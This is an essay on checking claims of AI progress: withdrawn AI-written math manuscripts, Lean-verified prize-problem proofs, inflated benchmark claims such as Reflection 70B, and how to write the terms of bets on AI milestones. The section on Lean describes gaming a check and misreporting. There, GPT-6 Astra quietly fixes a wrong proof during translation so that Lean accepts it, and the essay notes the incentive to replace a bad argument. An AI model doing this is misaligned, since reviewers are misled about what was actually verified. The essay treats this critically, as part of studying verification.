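On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not released, and withdrew three of them the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the manuscripts relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The three withdrawn manuscripts do not prove their theorems, though the theorems may still be true.

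The best-known case of a lowered standard is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London, with 30 judges and five-minute typed chats. Ten judges, or 33%, took the chatbot for a human. The university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, because it had fooled more than 30% of the judges.

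The university stated its 30% bar openly but presented it as Turing's. The bar and the five-minute limit both came from his prediction for about the year 2000, not from his criterion for passing. The chatbot's persona also gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. Its score of ten out of 30 judges was close even by the university's rule, since nine would have been exactly 30%. The 95% Wilson interval for that score runs from 19% to 51%. Kurzweil did not claim to have won his bet with Kapor, which requires two-hour interviews.

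Others couldn't reproduce the results announced for Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, head of the AI writing company HyperWrite, released the model on 5 September 2024 and called it the best open model in the world. He said he had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its own mistakes, and he published results in which it beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks. Anyone could download the model, so Artificial Analysis tested it within days. It scored lower than the original Llama model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

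Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but the testers could not see which model was answering, and some users suspected it was Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied that the server had used Claude. He also said a bug in his test code had inflated some of the scores.

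The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

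The solutions were correct, and finding them was useful. But Weil's wording suggested that GPT-5 had solved the problems itself, and OpenAI's staff deleted most of their posts. The following May, OpenAI announced that a newer model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that other researchers have since built on that result. So the broader claim, that OpenAI's models could settle open Erdős problems, came about seven months before the result that supported it.

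### What a proof checked in Lean establishes

Many of the mathematical claims of 2026 came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement in code, and Lean checks that every step of the proof follows. A reader still needs to look for the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and for extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean also accepts without proof. If Lean accepts a proof that uses neither, the formal statement almost certainly follows.

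Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so someone who writes "natural numbers" in the formal version has written a false statement, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept a disproof of it, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

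A person has to compare the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, with the original problem, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof. Someone also has to search the literature, because Lean will accept a proof that another mathematician published decades ago.

Companies often publish a written proof alongside the Lean code, and the two may not match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Astra used the correct version, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its translation. Lean accepted the translation even though the written proof was wrong, so this was not a check of the written proof.

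An AI told to keep going until Lean accepts its code has an incentive to repair or replace a bad argument. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. They rank the task as harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible in general. That result is about all possible texts, but experts can still check a particular theorem.

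### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Its official description lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts. In A and B, the flow stays smooth. In C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force may act on the fluid.

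OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved statements C and D. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once and took 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the Lean version and getting Lean to accept it.

OpenAI therefore had a computer-checked proof before it announced anything, which is much more than Shumer or Weil had. But as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reporters heard the claim on a press call before outsiders could read the proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* then noted that the published documents narrowed the claim. OpenAI had shown that a fluid can break down when a force acts on it, but many people would understand "solving Navier–Stokes" to include a fluid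 with no force acting on it.

Two weeks later, mathematicians said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared those pages with the Lean code. In one step, the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. In another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, the Lean version has a different bound and a different argument for it. The Lean check therefore doesn't cover the paper as written, though Bastounis and colleagues don't say the paper is wrong.

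Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but parts of the published argument still depend on human checking. In December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, said people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution with as much confidence as they had a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

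Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on closely related problems, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says it saw none of their work before they published it. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. A Lean file can't settle the dispute because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

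### The 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI also said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems, without naming them. For about a month, nobody outside the company could check the claim. The 722 manuscripts released in October, which cover 372 groups of related results, were a great improvement because outsiders could read the arguments.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Dividing the 372 groups by 4,000 gives about 9%, which isn't a success rate because a group may cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it thought minor. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

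About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that the unformalised ones might contain errors. Within a day it had withdrawn three and revised another 14, together about 2% of the total. The share with mistakes could be much higher, since hardly anyone had had time to read them.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. For now, each manuscript has to be judged separately. A Lean proof deserves far more trust than a written argument nobody has read,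 provided an outsider has compared the statement it proves with the original problem.

### Three more prize problems

By the end of November, AI-assisted work had produced three further claims on the Clay Institute's problems:

| Claim | Announced | Who outside the team checked the formal statement | Written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists, by 10 November | 1,147 pages, not public in mid-November |
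| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Members of the Lean community, by 21 November | A four-page note |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nobody in the days after the announcement | 79 pages |

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics. OpenAI claimed only the first half of the prize problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that physicists checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, but their check didn't require them to.

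The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement, and that separate programs checked the proof of about 17 million lines. This is unusually strong evidence because other people had written the statement and built the checking tools. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also reports that specialists had certified the proof.

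Alpöge admits he does not fully understand the proof. As of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. A bet that depends on the prize can therefore stay open even after the theorem is established.

The Navier–Stokes paper that Alpöge and Buckmaster posted on the same day has weaker support. Its proof depends on a numerical calculation, and they had not released the file that certifies the calculation.

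### Perfect olympiad scores and an enzyme

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect olympiad scores in 2026. If a company publishes its system's answers, an experienced olympiad grader can mark them but can't tell from them how the test was run. A perfect score could count as a result under contest conditions only if outsiders had the full logs or an independent body supervised the test.

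In biology, a result can be real even if the claim about who found it is wrong. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reported Anthropic's announcement on 23 September 2026. In the New York Times' later article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

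If the group is right, Claude may have had much of the answer before it started. That would be a form of contamination in which the answer leaked from a user's conversation instead of a published test. The enzyme system would be no less real, and Claude may still have added something. To find out, someone would need to compare the group's dated records and conversations with what Claude produced. The same kind of evidence could help settle the dispute between OpenAI and the two mathematicians.

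### Declaring a capability out of reach

People can also be too quick to say that AI cannot do something. A single failure is very weak evidence for that. By the usual 5% standard, one failed attempt is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%.

Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, recalls that people used to gloat over how bad language models were at mathematics. The Erdős episode of October 2025 gave them another reason to gloat, but it showed only that GPT-5 had not produced those ten solutions, not that a language model could never solve an open problem. One did so within months. Progress was also fast on ARC-AGI-3, where the best score in the standard harness rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months.

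More careful critics limited their comments to the present. The Decoder's article on the Erdős claims cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was saving time on tedious work such as literature searches. That was a reasonable description of the models then available, and later results don't contradict it.

Some of the criticism of the 722 manuscripts was poorly checked too. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results and being told it was "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's opinion of a difficult proof is weak evidence, whether favourable or not, and a badly written paper can still contain a correct argument.

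A claim that a system cannot do something, like a claim that it can, should name the system, the date, the number of attempts and the budget. Others can check the claim "Astra failed in all four attempts at this problem, with a limit of $300 each", and it stays true when a better model comes out. The claim "AI can't do mathematics" would need evidence about every system, including future ones.

### When to announce

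Researchers usually announce early to get credit for being first, since two teams may finish days apart. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September because of a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. When it had a proof, it contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge to offer a joint announcement, and learned that they had solved a related problem instead.

Companies also say they have a duty to warn people. OpenAI gave this reason in September, writing that it wanted the public to know about the pace of progress. The argument is strongest when the capability could do harm. If a model can break into company networks, defenders need to know within days, and a journal's review could take a year. The argument is weaker for a theorem about fluids. People can learn from the theorem how capable the model is, but they would have lost little by hearing about it a few weeks later.

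Companies also have financial reasons to announce results early. OpenAI was planning a stock market listing when it published the manuscripts, and Alpöge announced his Riemann proof in the week that Anthropic's shares began trading. This is a reason to give less weight to a company's own confidence in its results, though it doesn't make either claim false.

Early announcements also leave the work of checking to other people. Even at an optimistic rate of one manuscript per working day, one expert would need about three working years to check all 722. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, told The Verge that even reading the list of abstracts was overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have kept most of the benefit of publishing early and given experts a smaller,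 more reliable set to start with.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement on 11 September that criticised the companies' goals as out of line with those of mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, told NPR that the episode could have been a model of collaboration but had turned into a "scrappy, messy battle".

### Ways to get both speed and checking

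Researchers can prove that they had a result first without announcing it. They can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file, and release the file once outsiders have checked the work. Anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that the file existed when the hash was published, though this doesn't prove that the work is right.

An embargo gives experts or journalists the full work in advance if they agree to say nothing until a set date. Olympiad organisers tried a similar delay with AI companies in 2025. OpenAI's Yang–Mills committee worked partly like an embargo, because its five physicists saw the proof before the public did. But OpenAI had announced the result two weeks before they finished checking it, so the headlines still came first. OpenAI also chose the committee, which is a reason to let other experts repeat the check.

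The best protection against a false benchmark score is a test by an outsider with access to the same model. Artificial Analysis found the problem with Reflection 70B within a few days because the model was public. A company that wants people to believe a claim about an unreleased model can give an independent tester access before the announcement and agree that the tester may publish a bad result.

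Mathematicians can also write formal statements of problems before anyone claims a solution. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that about 240 Erdős problems had a statement in Lean, but only 17 of those had a solution in Lean. Like the items in an evaluation set, these statements can't be adjusted to suit an answer, although they can still contain mistakes.

Public lists of claimed solutions, such as the one Epoch AI keeps for FrontierMath Erdős, make it easier to follow claims after they are announced. A useful list would record who claimed each solution and when, whether Lean accepted it, who compared the statement with the problem, and whether anyone has found an earlier proof. It should define its labels, since people wrongly took Bloom's "open" to mean "unsolved". It should also keep withdrawn claims visible, as OpenAI did by adding a note to each of its three faulty manuscripts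 explaining the error.

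## Writing the terms of a bet on AI progress

When bettors write their terms, they don't yet know which reading of a vague word will favor them. After the deadline, each side has a reason to prefer the reading that helps it win. Alexander and Vitor, for example, had no rule in their bet for robots or for a red ball that looked orange.

Resolution criteria need to cover at least nine things:

| Term | What to write down | What can happen without it |
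|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, in words that a stranger would read the same way | The bettors argue about whether a robot counts as a farmer |
| Threshold | The score or success rate, and the number of attempts | One good picture in ten wins, when one side had meant most of them |
| System allowed | Version, tools, budget and human help | The same model scores 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Evidence accepted | Who has to run the test, and which leaks or shortcuts rule out a result | A company's unchecked announcement decides the bet |
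| Resolution source | The publication or body, and which version of its data | A corrected test moves a score across the threshold |
| Deadline | Whether it applies to the event or to its publication, and whether an early success counts | A model passes in December and the report comes out in January |
| Resolver | A named person or panel, and a replacement | Someone whom the terms never mention becomes the judge |
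| Appeal | Who can appeal, to whom and by when | Only one side can appeal, as in Caplan's bet with Barnett |
| Missing source | What replaces the source, or whether the bet is void | A prize or data series ends and nobody can settle the bet |

Most bets on AI also need a proxy, because the real disagreement is too broad to measure. A proxy can fail in two directions: the event can happen without the capability, or the capability can arrive without the event. Three common designs are a benchmark threshold, a panel's judgement and an economic statistic. They fail in different situations, as this table shows for a bettor who expects rapid progress:

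| Situation | Benchmark threshold | Panel's judgement | Economic statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model has memorised the test | Wins undeservedly, unless the terms exclude leaks | Probably loses, if the judges try new tasks | Loses |
| AI can do most office work, but few firms use it | Wins | Probably wins | Loses undeservedly |
| The economy booms for some other reason | Loses | Loses | Wins undeservedly |
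| AI is very capable, but the judges are too strict | Wins | Loses undeservedly | Wins only if firms use it |

### Benchmark thresholds

In April 2022 a post on an internet forum claimed a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) At even odds, they bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. Barnett later went through the list and explained what was wrong with it:

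| Milestone | What the terms required | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | Over 80% on every subject | Guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | Over 10³⁰ calculations, or $1 billion at cloud prices, for one model | Computing was doubling every six months, which would be enough |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
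| APPS, a set of programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level ones, with one program each that passes every test | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, with questions clearly absent from the training data | Gold was perhaps easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that does the dishes | Loads and empties a dishwasher with under 1% errors, in less than 120% of a person's time | He still thought this one was hard |
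| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Some of these comments are about bad forecasting. If a billion-dollar training run happens sooner than expected, the forecast was wrong, but the criterion is still valid. MATH and APPS, however, were bad proxies, because a model could pass them without the skill that Barnett thought they measured.

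Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH. Its creators had suggested it was difficult, and the best published score was 6.9%. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored over 50%. Barnett then downloaded the problems and found that ordinary algebra software could solve some of them. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, so it did not measure what the best models of 2022 could do. He could have checked both before offering the bet.

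The number of milestones also made him more likely to lose. If each of the seven had a 20% chance of occurring in time, independently of the others, the chance of at least two would be 42%. At 25% each, it would be about 56%. Someone can therefore think every item on a list unlikely and still be more likely than not to lose a bet on the whole list. In practice the milestones are related, since a better model may reach several at once, so these figures are only a rough guide.

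A milestone can also go unmet when the capability exists. The Tesla clause required the company to publish a credible error rate that included mistakes a human driver had prevented. Even perfect software would not have met the clause if Tesla never published that rate. One reader pointed out that experts might be able to program the dishwashing robot in a weekend but never bother to do it.

Errors in a test can also make a threshold impossible to reach, as with FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts near 90% for SWE-bench Verified, where the actual score was around 80%. It cites error rates of 5% to 10% as a reason to doubt that flawed problems held scores down. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the problems are flawed, which is enough to affect a bet on a score of 90%.

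The offer had a short list of milestones and a longer set of rules, which differed on how to measure cost. The list mentions "hardware that would cost $1bn", so a reader suggested that a £900 million computer planned by the British government might qualify. Barnett replied that the longer rules use the cost of one training run. A bet with two versions of its terms should state which one prevails.

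### What the odds showed

Two people took the bet. One staked $500 at even odds on the 2026 deadline. The other, Nathan Helm-Burger, accepted a second version with a deadline of 1 January 2030. He risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even on average.

Critics objected that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could sensibly refuse both versions. Barnett answered that the milestones were much easier than dangerous AI, so the same person should think them much more likely. Both points are reasonable, so the small number of takers is weak evidence of what people believed.

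People who expect a catastrophe also have less use for money that arrives afterwards. One critic added that the 2030 version offered a gain of only 33% over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year. Caplan dealt with the timing problem by paying upfront in a separate bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky will pay Caplan if that has not happened by 2030.

### Was Barnett right to concede early?

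An early concession is paying a bet before its deadline because one expects to lose. After the Minerva result, Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 one. Those are exactly the probabilities at which he would break even on average. By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

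Barnett had not yet lost under the terms. GPT-4 averaged about 86% on MMLU, but the terms required over 80% on every subject, and Barnett did not know whether OpenAI had published the scores for each subject. Even if GPT-4 had met that condition, it would have reached only one milestone, which was not enough for him to lose the bet.

The cost of conceding early depends on the chance of winning that Barnett gave up. If his side still had a 10% chance of winning each bet, waiting would have cost it an average of $400 on the 2026 bet and $300 on the 2030 bet. Conceding cost $500 on each, so it cost $300 more in total. In return, Barnett avoided what he expected to be years of people declaring victory early. He also thought any win would probably come from a technicality.

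That seems a sensible decision for him, and later events partly support his forecast. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that AI models won gold at the 2025 olympiad, which is one milestone if the results met the other conditions. A high score on MATH could have been a second, but the terms exclude results from models that had trained on test problems, and by 2024 readers of the original offer disagreed about whether MATH problems had leaked into training data.

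The concession is much weaker evidence for everyone else, because it shows only what Barnett expected. The market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* would still resolve on whether two milestones occurred by the end of 2025. One reader thought the concession should make people believe the original claim about dangerous AI, but Barnett disagreed. He had brought forward his median date for AI that does very well in college exams from about 2030 to 2025, but he still didn't expect AI to transform human life until 2047, though his earlier estimate was about 2070.

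Bettors who may concede early should agree on whether one partner's concession binds the other and whether the payment is final. Helm-Burger accepted Barnett's money but reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

### A panel's judgement

Human judges can reject a result that meets the letter of a test but misses its point. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, gave theirs broad discretion in a bet dated 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

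1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters
2. Read new novels and reliably answer similar questions, including about what the text only implies
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
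6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition
10. Convert written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

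Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000) to break even on average. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, he would need about an 89% chance on each, including the Pulitzer-calibre books. He can miss only two tasks, so he needs at least one of the three that cover the books, the screenplay and the discovery. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

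Both men also promised to donate their stakes whatever the outcome, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000. If he applies the same discount to Marcus's stake, winning gains him the equivalent of $1,000, so the break-even probability stays at 91%.

The bet is about whether the tasks are feasible, so Brundage doesn't lose just because no company has attempted one. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The system may be adjusted for different tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide.

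This deals with Barnett's dishwashing problem but creates another. A full test of one task could cost far more than the $22,000 at stake, and the terms don't fund it. The judges may therefore have to estimate what a system could do if somebody paid. The two men also have to agree on the judges, and the terms have no fallback if they can't. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided that risk by giving each side a seat on their committee.

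They have had to clarify two tasks since signing. The biographies and obituaries now have to match those in the New York Times in length and quality. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or within a small number of extra pages of them. They have yet to specify that number. A system would succeed if it converted every paper in a set of 20 from different areas of mathematics.

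Requiring 20 out of 20 is a strict standard, even though they describe the mathematical change as a softening. A system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of passing, and it would need a rate of almost 97% for an even chance. The judges have the final say and could accept 19, but neither bettor can know in advance whether they will.

The bet is still open, and only a few of its tasks have much evidence about them. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten tasks. The strongest evidence that AI can pass the proof task is the long Lean proofs of 2026. But the task is to convert the proof that the paper gives, and the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differed from the written one in places.

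GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support Brundage's side on the video-game task, though those games are played on small grids and the bet covers almost any new game. He could also cite the Navier–Stokes proof as a major discovery. Marcus could reply that mathematicians said they had learned little from it, which makes it hard to call the proof "paradigm-shifting".

The writing tasks depend most on taste. *Hurtling through 2026* makes a similar judgement more concrete by naming works to match or beat. Its hard test for AI-made games is a text adventure with ten hours of play that the author finds as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. According to two AI models the author consulted, no system had clearly done this. Marcus and Brundage could pick five past winners and ask judges to compare unpublished AI screenplays with lesser-known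 scripts of that standard, without telling them who wrote each one.

### An official statistic

Judges have very little to do in the bet on economic growth that the economist Ben Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill arranged in August 2026. Moll (2026), in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, sets out the condition. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter Q up to the end of 2033:

real US GDP per person in Q ≥ 1.15 × the highest quarterly figure up to a year before Q

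At 2% a year, close to the usual rate, growth of 15% takes about seven years. MacAskill's side needs it in one.

The comparison with the previous peak keeps a recovery from counting as explosive growth. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and returns to 100 a year later. It has grown by 18% but is no higher than its old peak, so MacAskill's side doesn't win. The rule also makes it harder for his side to win on a real boom after a recession, because growth from 85 to 115 within a year would be 35% but would take output only 15% above the old peak.

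Five people have money in the bet, divided into three pairs:

| Expects explosive growth | Stake | Expects none | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill's side breaks even with a 20% chance of winning, assuming a dollar is worth as much to them after explosive growth as before it. If they would value money only half as much in that richer world, they would need a 33% chance.

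The terms name the exact data series to use, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics start to include AI systems. Later revisions to the data don't reopen a settled bet.

The revision rule slightly favours MacAskill's side because any release can settle the bet. His side wins if an early estimate shows 16%, even if the BEA later cuts it to 14%. It also wins if the early estimate shows 14% and a revision before the end of the bet raises it to 16%.

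The stakes are in August 2026 dollars, adjusted by the consumer price index. If prices rose by 25%, MacAskill would pay Moll $12,500 instead of $10,000. The bettors have no joint account and rely on "an honor commitment backed by reputation".

Two gaps remain in the terms. The bettors will choose an arbiter only if they need one, and by then each side will know whom it wants. It is also unclear who picks the charity if MacAskill wins, because "he" in "Moll will direct $40,000 to a charity he chooses" could mean either man.

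The statistic can also miss what the bettors care about. If output per person grew by 12% a year for seven years, it would more than double, and Moll's side would still win. MacAskill's side could win because of a boom unrelated to AI, since "AI-driven" appears in the title but not in the condition. AI capability may also advance years before economic growth speeds up. Taylor quotes a forecast by Barnett that US growth will not exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, even though he expects a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress to look roughly right until about then.

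A second measure can catch some of what GDP misses. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another of Barnett's bets, this one with Ted Sanders. One side wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043. A second way to win also makes an accidental win more likely, so the odds should allow for it.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine and important. The bet will settle it only for one threshold and one period. If growth reaches 10%, both sides could reasonably say they were nearly right.

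### When the source no longer exists

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) combines several tests and requires a single AI system to pass all of them:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
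- explore all 24 rooms of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Requiring all four tests makes it harder for one weak test to settle the question. But the date then depends on whichever test is passed last, and that may be the Turing test, which was modelled on the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reports that the organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest.

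The 2018 final had four 25-minute rounds. In each round, each of the four judges questioned a different pair, made up of one chatbot and one human. A chatbot had to fool at least half the judges to win silver. If the judges couldn't tell a chatbot from a person and each guessed at random, it would still fail 31% of the time. The Metaculus question adds the word "reliably" but doesn't specify a number of contests.

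Because of the words "of the type", a similar test run by another organiser can settle the question. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself and resolved as "Ambiguous". With the "of the type" wording, somebody still has to decide which tests are similar enough. Metaculus' administrators have said they want reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, so Jones and Bergen's games with students would probably not qualify.

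In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027, compared with 19 April 2027 in August 2025. The middle half of the probability in the October forecast lay between 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, so at least 25% was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that a system has qualified without anyone running the tests, and others may not have updated their forecasts. Because the median is a forecast of when a system will be ruled to have passed four tests, it is a poor substitute for a forecast of when AI will match people.

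### Rewriting "AI can translate a legal contract"

Ana and Ben's first attempt at terms required 19 acceptable translations out of 20 leases. A fuller version might read:

| Term | Clause |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system translates 100 complete commercial leases from Spanish into English. The leases come from 100 different landlords. |
| Threshold | Ana wins if both lawyers accept at least 95 translations. Otherwise Ben wins. |
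| System allowed | Ana chooses one model version that the public can buy. It gets one attempt and $20 of computing per lease, with the same instructions each time. It may use a dictionary but not the web, and nobody may edit its work. |
| Evidence accepted | The landlords signed the leases after the model's release, and nobody has published or translated them. Carla, who has no stake, runs the test and keeps full logs. After three technical failures, a lease counts as rejected. |
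| Resolution source | The lawyers' written verdicts. They reject a translation if an error changes the rent, a date, a party or a duty, or if they would not let a client sign it. |
| Deadline | Ana chooses the test date, no later than 1 December 2027. The bet has only one test. If she doesn't request it, Ben wins. |
| Resolver | Carla counts the verdicts. Dev replaces her if she can't act. |
| Appeal | Within 14 days of the result, each side may challenge up to five verdicts. A third lawyer, whom the first two choose before the test, reviews them without seeing the earlier verdicts or who appealed. |
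| Missing source | The third lawyer replaces one who withdraws, and Carla then appoints another for appeals. If a second lawyer withdraws, the bet is void. |

The larger test makes luck much less important. A system that gets 90% of leases right wins about 6% of the time, down from 39% with 20 leases. One that gets 98% right loses less than 2% of the time. Allowing only one test lets Ana win early without giving her the extra chances that Alexander had. The lawyers also judge the 20 human translations suggested earlier, which don't count towards the result.

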